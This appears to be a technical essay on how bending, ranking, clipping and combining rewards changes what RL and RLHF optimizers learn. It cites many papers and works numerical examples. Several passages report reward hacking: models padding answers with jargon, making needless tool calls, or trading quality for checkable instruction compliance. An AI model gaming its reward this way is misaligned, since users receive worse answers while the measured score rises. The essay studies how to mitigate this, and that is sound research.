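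In evolution strategies, averaging the exponentials of scores, rather than the scores themselves, makes the optimizer tolerate settings that work only without noise. *Bridging Spherical Black-Box Optimizers* (Ackermann and Peluchetti, 2026) compares the two averages on a standard test function with a sharp best point and a broad, mediocre valley. As the noise increased, the optimum for the plain average moved into the valley, where noisy copies of a setting also score fairly well, while the optimum for averaged exponentials stayed near the best point.

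Risk-seeking can also encourage a language model to explore. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) uses pass/fail marks. Bending the individual marks would only shift and rescale them, but the method takes the logarithm of the average exponential reward for each prompt. If the model passes with probability p, this is log(1 + p(eᵇ − 1))/b, where b sets the strength. A small improvement near p = 0 therefore counts eᵇ times as much as one near p = 1, or 7.4 times as much for b = 2. Across five models and six benchmarks, this method did better than GRPO when the models had many attempts. With more than 256 attempts, several models did worse after GRPO than with no training, but better after risk-seeking training. However, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did no better with many attempts after risk-seeking training than before it.

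With a KL penalty, bends matter even without uncertainty, because the best policy depends on the gaps between scores. Changing the penalty can have the same effect as bending the reward. The usual penalty, KL(π‖π_ref), averages over the trained policy's answers, but some algorithms reverse the direction and average over the reference policy's answers. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) proves that this reversal has the same effect on the best policy as keeping the usual penalty and applying a particular convex bend to the reward.

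For example, suppose the reference policy gives three answers equally often, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and β is 0.5. Under the usual penalty, each answer is 7.4 times as likely as the next worse one. Under the reversed penalty, the best answer is 5.7 times as likely as the middle one, but the middle one is only 1.8 times as likely as the worst.

### The log-sigmoid transformation

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived a bend from the goal of making the trained model behave like the reference policy restricted to "good" answers. By Bayes' rule, the target probability of an answer is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · p(good|x, y). To allow stronger or weaker training, they raised p(good|x, y) to the power 1/β.

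KL-penalized training with a reward u gives probabilities proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(u(x, y)/β). The two expressions match if

u(x, y) = log p(good|x, y).

It remains to define "good". Wang and colleagues choose a *reference answer* for each prompt and call an answer good if a judge would prefer it to that one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this has probability σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)), where r_ref(x) is the reference answer's score. Their Theorem 1 follows. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, KL-penalized training reaches the goal with the reward

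u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)).

Training on comparisons leaves an unknown constant C(x) in every score for a prompt, so scores for different prompts have no common zero. A bend applied to the raw scores would therefore fall in a different place for each prompt. Subtracting the reference score fixes this because the constant appears in both scores and cancels.

| Chance of beating the reference answer | Raw score minus reference score | Transformed score |
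|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −6.91 | −6.91 |
| 1% | −4.60 | −4.61 |
| 50% | 0 | −0.69 |
| 99% | 4.60 | −0.010 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | −0.001 |

The transformation hardly changes the gaps between poor answers but nearly removes those between very good ones. Wang and colleagues compare two answers that beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. With β = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the better answer over the other by 10, while training on transformed scores multiplies them by only 1.01. A smaller β widens the contrast, and at β = 0.1 the factors are about 11 billion and 1.09.

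Wang and colleagues argue that if the reference answer is already good, a person would see little difference between these two answers. But under the Bradley–Terry model, which the theorem assumes, a gap of 2.31 means that judges comparing them directly prefer the better one 91% of the time. This implies that people notice the difference, though it may be unimportant. Their stronger argument is that a learned reward model probably can't tell such answers apart reliably, so a factor of 10 would mostly amplify its errors.

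The effect also depends on the reference answer. If the designer replaced it with one as good as the weaker of the two answers, their chances of beating it would be 50% and 91%, and the transformed scores would multiply the odds by 1.8 instead of 1.01.

In their single-reward experiments, Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model with PPO to be either helpful or harmless. For harmlessness, the reference answers were variations on "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they used the estimated 85th percentile of the scores that the model's own answers received before this training. They measured success with a larger reward model and with a separate PaLM 2 judge. On both measures, models trained on transformed scores won more often than models trained on raw scores at every level of KL divergence they tested.

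At similar divergences, the transformed scores led to fewer answers with very low or extremely high rewards. They also led to fewer lists and less advice to consult a professional, both of which raised the raw reward without making answers better.

In a further test on helpfulness, subtracting the reference score without applying the log-sigmoid changed nothing, as expected, because it shifts the scores of all answers to a prompt by the same amount. Applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting the reference score gave worse results than the raw rewards. The benefit therefore depended on where the bend fell for each prompt. All the evaluators were language models, and one was trained on the same preference data as the reward being optimized, so that evaluator and the reward could share some errors.

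### Replacing scores with ranks or quantiles

The log-sigmoid transformation still depends on the size of the gaps between scores. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (QRPO; Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) replaces each score with its quantile among the reference policy's answers to the same prompt. An optimizer that receives only these quantiles is unaffected by any increasing transformation of the original scores, even a different one for each prompt. Comparisons without noise supply only an order within each prompt, so the setup is sound for them by the test in the first section.

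Quantiles also make the best KL-penalized policy easier to calculate. Its formula contains Z(x), the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's answers. Z is usually hard to estimate because rare, high rewards dominate the average. For normally distributed rewards and β = 0.1, a usable estimate would require about 10⁴⁰ samples. Quantiles of a continuous score are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Z becomes the integral of exp(t/β) from 0 to 1. This equals β(exp(1/β) − 1) for every prompt. QRPO can therefore calculate a target probability for a single answer, whereas DPO needs a pair so that Z cancels. With β = 0.1, training makes answers above the 77th percentile more likely and all others less likely.

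Converting scores to quantiles discards how much better one answer is than another. One prompt's answers may be nearly identical in quality while another's range from excellent to dangerous, but both sets get quantiles from 0 to 1. With a KL penalty weight of β = 0.1, the best policy therefore has a KL divergence of 1.3 from the reference policy on both prompts.

The new spacing comes from the reference policy's habits. Suppose the chemistry model is trained on the average quantile, without a KL penalty, and ties count as half:

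| Reference policy's answers (wrong, bare, full) | Quantiles | Success rate needed to attempt the full solution |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 40%, 10% | 0.25, 0.70, 0.95 | 64% |
| 10%, 20%, 70% | 0.05, 0.20, 0.65 | 25% |

The designer's ratings of the three kinds of answer are the same in both rows. A stronger reference policy makes the trained model take more risks, because a wrong answer now ranks below only a few more of the reference policy's answers than a bare result does, and so scores only slightly lower.

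QRPO did well in tests against DPO and two other methods, with 225 trained models per method. Its Llama model, trained on the Magpie-Air dataset, won 50.6% of comparisons on a chat benchmark that corrects for answer length, against 49.2% for the best alternative. On programming problems scored by the share of tests passed, QRPO reached 32.7% and DPO 30.2%. These results don't isolate the effect of quantiles, because the methods also differ in other ways. For Magpie-Air, QRPO used only one reference answer per prompt, which reduces the estimated quantile to a pass/fail mark of 1 if the training answer scores at least as high as the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

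Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested ranks more directly in *GOPO*. They kept the GRPO algorithm but replaced its standardized rewards with evenly spaced ranks, from 2 for the best answer in a group to −2 for the worst. With GPT-5 as the judge, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way on summarization won 52% to 61% of comparisons with its GRPO counterpart at the same training step, and one trained on chat won 46% to 59%. GOPO typically reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps.

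Some of that speed may come from larger updates rather than better information. With groups of eight, the average squared advantage is 1.71 times as large under GOPO as under GRPO. Larger advantages weaken the KL penalty relative to the reward, as a smaller β would, and Choi and colleagues report that GOPO models move away from the reference policy faster. Comparing GOPO with a version of GRPO whose advantages are multiplied by √1.71 (about 1.3) would separate the two explanations.

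Ranks can also supplement a score instead of replacing it. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) adds a bounded rank adjustment to pass/fail marks to distinguish between answers with the same mark. It uses ranks alone when no reliable check exists.

Designers can also transform quantiles to suit how people will use the model. Balashankar and colleagues consider a model whose users will apply best-of-n, where improving the top answers matters most, as with max@k. For n = 4, they calculate that the convex reward exp(10u) works well, where u is the answer's quantile. If attackers may instead try n times to get a harmful answer, the worst answer matters most, and the concave reward −exp(−10u) works better. In experiments with PaLM 2 models, these transformations improved win rates over the best existing methods by up to 8% for best-of-4 and up to 5% for worst-of-4.

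### Ordinal reinforcement learning

QRPO and GOPO convert the order of scores into numbers and average them. *Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning* instead compares actions by how likely each is to earn a better grade than the others. It supports this with a medical example in which averaging lets enough cured patients make up for a death, unless the designer makes the penalty for a death infinite.

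In multi-step tasks, the algorithm keeps discounted counts of the grades it expects after each action. When a step earns grade i, the algorithm adds 1 to the count for i, and it adds the counts expected from the next state, multiplied by γ. It divides each count by the total to get that grade's share. An action's value is the probability that a grade drawn from its shares beats one drawn from another available action's shares, averaged over all the other actions, with a tie counting as half a win.

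The main objection is that order alone can't settle choices between gambles, as in the chemistry marks example. The algorithm still makes these choices, so its comparison rule must add information that the grades don't contain.

With two actions, the break-even point is 50%, because the rule counts every win equally, however large. A treatment that cures 51% of patients and kills the other 49% therefore beats one that keeps everyone stable. The medical example was meant to rule out this kind of trade. The paper suggests that designers could add a separate rule to avoid the lowest grade completely, but that rule would go beyond comparing chances of winning.

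The choice can also depend on irrelevant options. Suppose the bold action earns the top grade 55% of the time and the bottom grade otherwise, while the cautious action always earns the middle grade. With only these two actions, the bold one wins by 0.55 to 0.45. Now add a third action that always earns the bottom grade. The cautious action always beats the third, while the bold action beats it with probability 0.775, counting a tie as half a win. Averaged over the other two actions, the cautious action's win probability is 0.725 and the bold action's is 0.663, so the choice switches to the cautious action.

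Dividing by the total also removes the effect of how many grades a run receives, so the algorithm scores one good step the same as a hundred equally good steps.

The paper's experiments don't test these problems. They cover two simulated control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a jointed arm, and the paper assumes that each action has a predictable result. To imitate poorly designed rewards, the experimenters subtracted the lowest reward from every reward and divided the results by 100. On the arm task, a neural network trained on ordinal rewards succeeded nearly every time after 1,000 episodes, compared with about 60% for one trained on the altered numerical rewards. With the original rewards, numerical learning did about as well as ordinal learning. The alteration was a positive affine transformation, so the experiment shows that ordinal learning is robust to a poor choice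 of zero and unit, but not how it chooses between gambles.

### When a bend corrects the scores

A bend is a correction if there is evidence that the original spacing misrepresents what the designer wants. In the first section, the designer's choices between gambles showed that a bare result deserved 7.5 instead of 6. Changing the marks to 0, 7.5 and 10 is a concave bend, and it makes the optimizer's choices match the designer's. Likewise, if new human judgments show that a reward model puts its highest-scoring answers too far apart, shrinking those gaps is a correction.

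If the scores already measure what the designer wants on an accurate interval scale, any bend introduces a new value judgment, because it changes which gambles the optimizer takes. The bends for best-of-n are an exception because they leave the goal unchanged and adapt the training reward to how people will use the answers.

The log-sigmoid transformation combines both. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and the designer has decided that an answer only needs to beat a reference answer, the theorem determines how to bend the scores. That decision and the choice of reference answer are value judgments.

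When scores carry only an order, no spacing is more accurate than another. Choi and colleagues reasonably distrust the size of reward-model scores, but evenly spaced ranks also have sizes, and training will weigh those sizes against each other and against the KL penalty. To choose a spacing deliberately, the designer has to supply information that the order lacks, such as how likely a full solution must be to succeed before the model should attempt it.

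## What do clipping, ceilings and saturation do?

*Clipping* replaces every score above an upper limit with that limit, and every score below a lower limit with the lower limit. Unlike a strictly increasing transformation, it can give the same score to answers that had different scores. An upper limit alone is a *ceiling*. With a ceiling of 6, the chemistry marks 0, 6 and 10 become 0, 6 and 6. Nobody can recover the original marks from the clipped ones, and an optimizer that receives only the clipped marks gets no signal to favour a full solution over a bare result, even if the model could produce a full solution every time.

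*Saturation* compresses high scores but keeps them distinct. For example, the function tanh(x/5) turns marks of 0, 6 and 10 into 0, 0.83 and 0.96. The full solution still scores highest, but the chance of success that makes it worth attempting rises from 60% to 86%. A designer who knows the formula can recover the original marks.

Saturation doesn't change which answer best-of-n sampling picks, but after clipping it chooses arbitrarily among the answers at the ceiling. Both can change what an optimizer that maximizes average reward chooses. Rounding can turn saturation into clipping. The logistic function σ(t) never reaches 1, but in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in machine learning, it rounds to exactly 1 for every t above about 6.2.

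Either transformation can create a *flat region*, a range of outputs among which the transformed reward differs too little to guide learning.

### Clipped rewards in Atari games

In 2015, DeepMind's DQN learned to play dozens of Atari video games with the same training settings. The games award very different numbers of points. A rally in Pong is worth 1, while a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600. DQN's training clipped the reward at each step to between −1 and 1 so that one learning rate would work for all the games.

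Most rewards in these Atari games are worth more than 1 point, so clipping made nearly all of them worth 1. Three 10-point rewards were then worth 3 in total, while one 200-point reward was worth only 1. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) points out that the clipped agent maximizes how often it gets a reward instead of how much it gets. In Ms. Pac-Man, it got the same reward for eating a ghost as for eating a pellet worth 25 points.

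An agent like DQN trains a network to predict future returns. Pop-Art, a replacement for clipping, leaves the game's rewards unchanged and rescales the network's training targets. It keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation s of the targets, and trains the network on (target − μ)/s. To get a prediction in points, the agent multiplies the network's output by s and adds μ.

Whenever μ and s change, this conversion would suddenly change the predictions for every state. Pop-Art prevents this by adjusting the network's last layer at the same moment. It multiplies the layer's weights by s/s_new and changes its offset b to (sb + μ − μ_new)/s_new, which leaves every prediction in points unchanged. Pop-Art changes how the network learns without changing the goal. Because it applies a positive affine transformation to the predictions rather than adding a constant to each step's reward, it doesn't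 favour longer runs as the added constant did in the two-room world.

Clipping rewards and Pop-Art, which normalizes the learning targets, both make it easier to use a single learning rate across games because they reduce how much the size of the gradient varies. Across 57 games, the typical length of the gradient varied by a factor of more than a million with neither method and by nearly 10,000 with clipping. With Pop-Art, it stayed between about 1 and 20 for 95% of the games.

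The effect on scores was mixed. Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping on 32 of the 57 games. The median difference in normalized score was only +0.4%, but the mean was +34% because a few games improved by a very large amount. In Ms. Pac-Man, the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts. In Time Pilot, it learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which earns many points and leads to the next level. The clipped agent shot at anything that moved and scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues suggest that neither agent took this long-run difference into account, because their discount factor of 0.99 made them ignore rewards more than a dozen or so seconds away.

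So clipping changed the goal, but in many games the new goal was a good guide to the old one. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) makes the same point, that counting rewards regardless of size suits the design of many Atari games. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) trained one agent on all 57 games and measured its median score as a percentage of human performance:

| | Clipped rewards | Original rewards |
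|---|---|---|
| With Pop-Art | 110% | 101% |
| Without Pop-Art | about 60% | close to 0% |

*Observe and Look Further* (2018) found that Pop-Art performed significantly worse than the existing method in another Atari agent. That agent saw highly rewarding states from the beginning, possibly before Pop-Art's running statistics had adjusted.

*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tested Pop-Art on a simple game of catch. With all rewards multiplied by 1,000, a learner with Pop-Art scored 0.996 and the same learner without it scored 0.002. With rewards multiplied by 0.001, neither learned anything. Perfect normalization would have fixed both cases. Pop-Art may have failed on the small rewards because implementations often put a lower limit on the estimated variance to avoid numerical errors, and the variance of very small rewards can fall below it.

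### Accurate rewards with small differences

Flat regions can slow training even if a reward ranks every answer correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this through *reward variance*. For one prompt, this is the average squared difference between an answer's reward and the mean reward, over the answers that the model being trained currently gives. Accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model, is the share of answer pairs that it puts in the right order. Saturation can reduce the variance almost to zero without affecting accuracy.

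Razin and colleagues prove that the time training needs to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least a constant times

V^(−1/3),

where V is the reward variance at the start, averaged over the training prompts. The bound applies to the reward used in training and to any other measure of quality. If saturation makes every gap ten times smaller, V becomes 100 times smaller and the minimum time about 4.6 times longer. (The constant depends on the KL penalty, the length of the answers and the network, among other things.)

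The proof relies on the softmax function, which language models use to turn scores into probabilities. The softmax makes the gradient small whenever the reward variance is small. The gradient could still grow quickly once training starts, but Razin and colleagues rule this out by showing that the higher derivatives are small too. *MMR1* (2025) shows, in the other direction, that the expected improvement from a REINFORCE update is at least proportional to the reward variance.

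A second theorem shows that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that misorders almost every pair of answers can be fast. The theorem assumes a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each answer. The accurate reward model ranks the answers correctly but gives them all rewards between 0 and 1/T, so training time grows at least in proportion to T. The inaccurate one gives a single good answer a reward of 1 and all the others rewards near 0, in the wrong order, so the policy soon learns to give the good answer.

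The designer could multiply the accurate rewards by T, but Razin and colleagues note that the accurate model could also give a high reward to some answer that the policy almost never produces. Its rewards would then cover a wide range and still be flat across the answers the policy currently tends to produce.

A ceiling reduces the variation in a model's scores as the model improves. Suppose its scores on a prompt, before clipping, are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If their average is 2 below the ceiling, the clipped scores have a variance of 0.96. The variance falls to 0.34 when the unclipped average reaches the ceiling, and to 0.006 when that average is 2 above it.

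To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with several reward models. A stronger reward model stood in for human judgment and provided the "true" reward. They put all rewards on a common overall scale. Four of the rewards were:

| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on Pythia's own answers | 0.630 | 66% |
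| Reward model trained on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 59% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward, with smaller differences | 0.111 | 100% |

The true reward rose much more slowly when training used one reward model than when it used others that were less accurate. For the first couple of epochs, one of the imperfect reward models even raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. With longer training, though, the gains from imperfect reward models levelled off sooner and could reverse.

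Across six reward models, the variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one epoch, while accuracy on the model's own answers correlated at −0.28. Six models is a small sample, and in four similar experiments with a 1-billion-parameter model, the correlation for variance was only 0.26 to 0.41.

Razin and colleagues made the low-variance reward by multiplying the true reward by 0.001 on half of the prompts, not by clipping or saturating it. Those prompts therefore had almost no influence on training. They used RLOO, which, like Dr. GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does, which would have cancelled the factor of 0.001. The experiment therefore supports the theorem for optimizers that are sensitive to scale, but provides little evidence about GRPO.

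High variance isn't enough either. In a comparison of four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gain in the reward being trained on for all three 1-billion-parameter language models tested. But it was also the least accurate, and it never produced the largest gain in true reward. The reward model that did was different for each language model, since reward variance depends on which answers a language model tends to give.

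### When every answer gets the same mark

A pass/fail reward is an extreme case of clipping. *What Broke & Why* (2026) compares it to two flat plateaus with a cliff between them. Wrong answers all get the same reward, however close they came to being right. If all the answers in a GRPO group pass, or all fail, each reward equals the group average and every advantage is 0.

If a model solves a problem with probability p, a group of G answers will be all correct or all wrong with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. Bay and Yearick applied this formula to their 215,608 mathematics problems and found that 44% of groups of eight would produce no update, as would 17% of even the groups of 64.

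Such groups can still affect training if there is a KL penalty, because only the reward's part of the update disappears (*ExTra*, 2026). *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained a model on 190 problems that it had solved either every time or never in 512 attempts. The KL penalty dominated the updates, so they mainly limited how far the model could move from the reference policy.

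The best-known remedy is *dynamic sampling*, from *DAPO* (2025). It discards groups in which every answer got the same mark and samples new prompts until the batch is full. It was the last of five changes to GRPO, and adding it raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME from 42 to 50. The discarded groups would have contributed nothing to the update, so on average dynamic sampling doesn't change the update's direction. It makes updates larger and less noisy, but it needs more samples, 3.5 times as many in Bay and Yearick's simulation.

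*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticizes dynamic sampling for concentrating training on medium-difficulty problems, because it discards nearly all the groups that hard problems produce. But plain GRPO has the same bias, because it learns nothing from those groups either. *Reinforce-Ada* samples more answers to hard problems, which raises the chance of finding a correct one.

Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *Learning from Hard Prompts*. They calculate that dynamic sampling strengthens the average penalty for wrong answers more than the average credit for right ones. With p = 0.1 and groups of eight, the factors are 1.92 and 1.00. But dynamic sampling doesn't change the advantages in each group it keeps, which always add up to 0. The factors differ only because the average before filtering includes many wrong answers with an advantage of 0.

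The proposed remedy doubles the advantages of correct answers when fewer than half of the group is correct. It raised average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks by about 5% over the best alternative. In large groups, this multiplies a prompt's weight by 2 − p on average, so the gain may come from giving hard prompts more weight.

Other methods use information from sources other than the reward. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) compared four of them on small Qwen3.5 models. Two use only the model's own uncertainty or confidence, and performed about as well as GRPO. The other two train on a stronger model's solutions, and did better than GRPO on image tasks but worse on text and video. The paper's own method, which puts the stronger model's help into the prompt, did better than all four.

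A designer can also add a second score, such as the bonus for diverse answers in *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025). When all answers are equally correct, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the weight of the bonus, so even a tiny bonus determines the whole update.

Partial credit makes the reward change gradually instead of abruptly. *DAPO* replaced the sudden penalty for overlong answers with one that grows from 0 to 1 over the last 4,096 tokens before the length limit, which raised the AIME score from 38 to 41. But partial credit can also teach the wrong behavior. *What Broke & Why* describes a search agent whose reward measured the overlap between its answer and the correct one. This gave the answers in a group different scores, as intended, but the agent learned to make huge numbers of needless tool calls and its training collapsed.

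### The case for ceilings

Flat regions can also be useful for limiting *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured reward while the intended quality falls or stays the same. If very high scores mostly reflect a reward model's errors, a designer may want training to stop optimizing for them.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, revised in November 2026, propose two principles. Rewards should be bounded, and they should rise quickly at first and then level off. Their own method, Preference as Reward, uses

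σ(r − r_ref),

averaged over several reference answers from the starting model. This is the chance of beating the reference answer, and the log-sigmoid transformation from the previous section is its logarithm. The log-sigmoid has a ceiling but no floor, while the sigmoid has both.

Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with PPO for one epoch, using a reward model that ranked about 70% of test pairs correctly. They then used DeepSeek-V3 to judge the trained models against the starting model on a chat benchmark, correcting for answer length.

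| Reward used in training | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning (starting model) | 50% |
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score minus running mean, divided by running standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Min-max: score rescaled so that the lowest so far is 0 and the highest 1 | 67.0% |
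| Centered sigmoid | 70.8% |

Training on raw scores badly degraded the model. Its answers more than doubled in length, and some were meaningless strings of impressive-sounding technical words.

Fu and colleagues recommend bounded rewards, but clipping failed completely in their study, probably because the limits moved. As the policy found answers with higher scores, the running mean rose and raised the ceiling, so the policy could always gain more reward. In a separate test, they used fixed ceilings, such as 5, and found that lower ceilings reduced reward hacking.

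Their experiment with a steep sigmoid shifted to the right by 3 supports the second principle. This sigmoid's slope at the starting point is about 0.0004, compared with 0.25 for the ordinary centered sigmoid. Training began slowly, as Razin and colleagues' theorem would suggest, and reward hacking followed later. Leaving out the reference score gave worse results, as it did with the log-sigmoid.

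The reward model's errors also suggest where the reward should level off. The probability σ(r − r_ref) matched DeepSeek-V3's judgments fairly well up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a reward 1.4 higher than the reference answer's. Above that, higher scores were a poor indicator of quality.

The floor has a drawback that these experiments don't measure. Suppose one policy always gives an answer that scores 1 below the reference, and another is equally likely to score 1 above or 10 below. The sigmoid gives them average rewards of 0.27 and 0.37, so training favours the second policy, even though half its answers are terrible. The log-sigmoid gives them −1.3 and −5.2, so training favours the first. Where very bad answers do serious harm, a ceiling without a floor, as in the log-sigmoid, is safer.

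Fu and colleagues also acknowledge that the sigmoid does little to improve the best model reached during training. Its main benefit is that quality stays high for longer, so the exact stopping point matters less.

### Why min-max scaling does nearly as well

At any given moment, min-max scaling is a positive affine transformation, so it can't change which answers have the higher average reward. Yet it led to 67%, compared with 0.1% for raw scores.

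The size of the reward relative to the KL penalty may explain this, though this is an inference, not a finding of the study. Dividing the reward by its range R has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying the KL coefficient β by R. Fu and colleagues set β to only 0.005, so if the range were 20, min-max scaling would be equivalent to training on raw scores with a β of 0.1. In their separate test with raw scores, raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward model's score but improved the win rate.

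The range also never shrinks. Whenever the policy finds an answer with a record score, the range grows, and all later rewards become smaller relative to the penalty. Min-max scaling therefore levels off over time, even though it is linear at each moment.

The balance between reward and penalty could also explain why dividing by the standard deviation failed. For 33,000 normally distributed scores (about the number of training examples), the range is roughly eight standard deviations, so min-max scaling makes rewards about eight times smaller than dividing by the standard deviation does. Smaller learning steps are a less likely explanation because the PPO software rescaled the advantages in each batch, which cancels a change in their overall size but not in the balance between reward and penalty.

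Fu and colleagues instead emphasize the critic. Large rewards make returns harder to predict, and a poor critic makes the policy's updates erratic. Their loss curves support this for raw scores. But dividing by the standard deviation also keeps rewards small, and it failed, though the moving average may have caused a separate problem by constantly changing what the critic had to predict. To separate the explanations, one could train on raw scores while raising β in proportion to their range. If the KL penalty explains the difference, the results should match those of min-max scaling.

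Reward size alone can't explain the results, because the win rate fell during a second epoch with min-max scaling but stayed high with the sigmoid. Min-max scaling rewards an extra point equally at every score, whereas with the sigmoid an extra point adds about 1/38 as much reward at a lead of 5 as at a lead of 0.

### Smaller effects under GRPO

Fu and colleagues found that the sigmoid made less difference with GRPO than with PPO, which they attribute to GRPO's lack of a critic. On Llama3.1-8B, GRPO's final win rate was about 62% with the sigmoid and 52% with raw scores. On Qwen3-4B-Base, raw scores did slightly better, with 84% against the sigmoid's 81%.

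GRPO's division by the standard deviation probably contributes too, because it undoes much of the saturation. Suppose three answers lead the reference by 5, 6 and 8:

| Reward | Values | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Raw lead | 5, 6, 8 | −1.07, −0.27, 1.34 |
| Sigmoid | 0.9933, 0.9975, 0.9997 | −1.33, 0.26, 1.07 |
| Ceiling at 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 0, 0, 0 |

The sigmoid makes the differences between high scores hundreds of times smaller, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which makes the differences large again. GRPO therefore pushes the model towards the highest scores almost as strongly as before. A fixed ceiling stops this because it makes all scores above it equal, and dividing equal scores leaves them equal. Designers who want to prevent this push can use a fixed ceiling or drop the division.

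### Limits on part of a reward

Designers often limit only one part of a reward. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. The model went from meeting 22% of the instructions to meeting 41%, but the quality of its answers fell from 3.98 to 2.16. The remedy was a bonus for answers whose likelihood under the original model lies within a certain range.

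| Bonus | Instructions met | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Lower and upper limit | 29% | 4.01 |
| Lower limit only | 31% | 3.51 |
| Upper limit only | 43% | 2.16 |

Without the upper limit, the model raised its likelihood further by writing longer answers. Using both limits together preserved quality but eliminated most of the gain in following instructions.

A floor can prevent a few extreme penalties from dominating training. *LongR* (2026) used a reward with a maximum of 1 and no floor. Adding a floor of −1 slightly raised the model's score on a long-document test, from 36.2 to 37.0.

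A limit on what the grader reads can hide a problem, just as a limit on the score can. In *CoRe* (2026), a model rewrote search queries, and the grader read each rewrite only up to a maximum length. Text beyond that point didn't affect the reward, so the rewrites could keep growing longer without changing the reward curve.

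## When is it legitimate to add scores of different kinds?

A designer often has several scores for the same answer, such as its quality and the time it took, but the optimizer needs a single reward. The usual solution is a weighted sum. Suppose answer A scores 8 for quality and takes 3 seconds, while answer B scores 6 and takes 0.5 seconds.

| Combined score | Answer A | Answer B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
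| Quality minus seconds | 5 | 5.5 | B |
| Quality minus minutes | 7.95 | 5.99 | A |
| Quality per second | 2.67 | 12 | B |
| Quality per minute | 160 | 720 | B |

The winner depends on the unit of time if we subtract time, but not if we divide by it, because switching from seconds to minutes then multiplies both results by 60 and B stays ahead.

### The exchange rate in a weighted sum

Subtracting seconds from quality deducts one quality point per second. Subtracting minutes deducts only a sixtieth of a point per second. Answer A is 2 points better and 2.5 seconds slower, so it wins whenever the deduction is less than 0.8 points per second. A designer who leaves out the weights still sets an exchange rate between time and quality, because omitting them gives both a weight of 1.

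Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, derive the exchange rate for the indexes that governments use to compare countries. Suppose a country loses one unit of variable j. To keep its index I the same, it needs to gain approximately

(∂I/∂xⱼ) / (∂I/∂xᵣ)

units of variable r. For a weighted sum this is wⱼ/wᵣ, however much of each variable the country already has. People who build such indexes usually give a larger weight to whatever they consider more important. But the importance of wildlife relative to income doesn't depend on whether one counts income in euros or millions of euros, while the correct weight does.

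Dividing each score by its maximum or its standard deviation removes the original unit, but the data then determine how much of one score offsets a given amount of the other. Suppose the quality of a model's answers has a standard deviation of 2 points and their time has a standard deviation of 1 second. With equal weights on the standardized scores, one extra second offsets 2 points of quality. If the standard deviation of the times later falls to 0.1 seconds, one extra second offsets 20 points, even though nobody's preference for speed has changed.

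### Rankings that survive a change of unit

Economists have studied this problem in pollution indexes. Welsch gives a Dutch example in *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices*. Between 1980 and 1985, sulphur dioxide pollution fell from 210 to 200 kilograms per hectare, while phosphorus pollution rose from 306 to 310 kilotons. The average fell from 258 to 255. But one kiloton of phosphorus does about as much damage as ten kilotons of nitrogen, so the phosphorus could equally be reported as 3,060 and 3,100 kilotons of nitrogen. The average then rises from 1,635 to 1,650. The geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product, falls either way, from 253.5 to 249.0 with the phosphorus figures and from 801.6 to 787.4 with the nitrogen equivalents.

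Ebert and Welsch (2004), in *Meaningful environmental indices*, worked out which combined rankings stay the same under such changes. The table gives their results, as reported in Welsch's survey, for continuous rankings in which raising every score improves the outcome. A ranking is continuous if a small enough change in the scores never reverses a strict preference.

| What may change | Rankings that survive |
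|---|---|
| Each score's unit and zero, separately | the ranking by one score alone |
| Each score's zero separately, and a unit common to all | weighted sums |
| A zero and a unit common to all | weighted sums and some more complicated forms |
| Each score's unit separately (positive scores with real zeros) | weighted products, such as the geometric mean |
| A unit common to all (positive scores with real zeros) | any ranking that stays the same when all scores are multiplied by the same number |

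A weighted sum needs a common unit because changing one score's unit by itself has the same effect as changing its weight. Moving a score's zero point doesn't change how the options rank, since it adds the same constant to every option's total.

A weighted product multiplies the scores after raising each to a power, as in x₁ᵃ × x₂ᵇ. Changing the unit of one score multiplies every option's product by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities* (Tsui and Weymark, 1997) proves that for positive scores, no other continuous rankings have this property.

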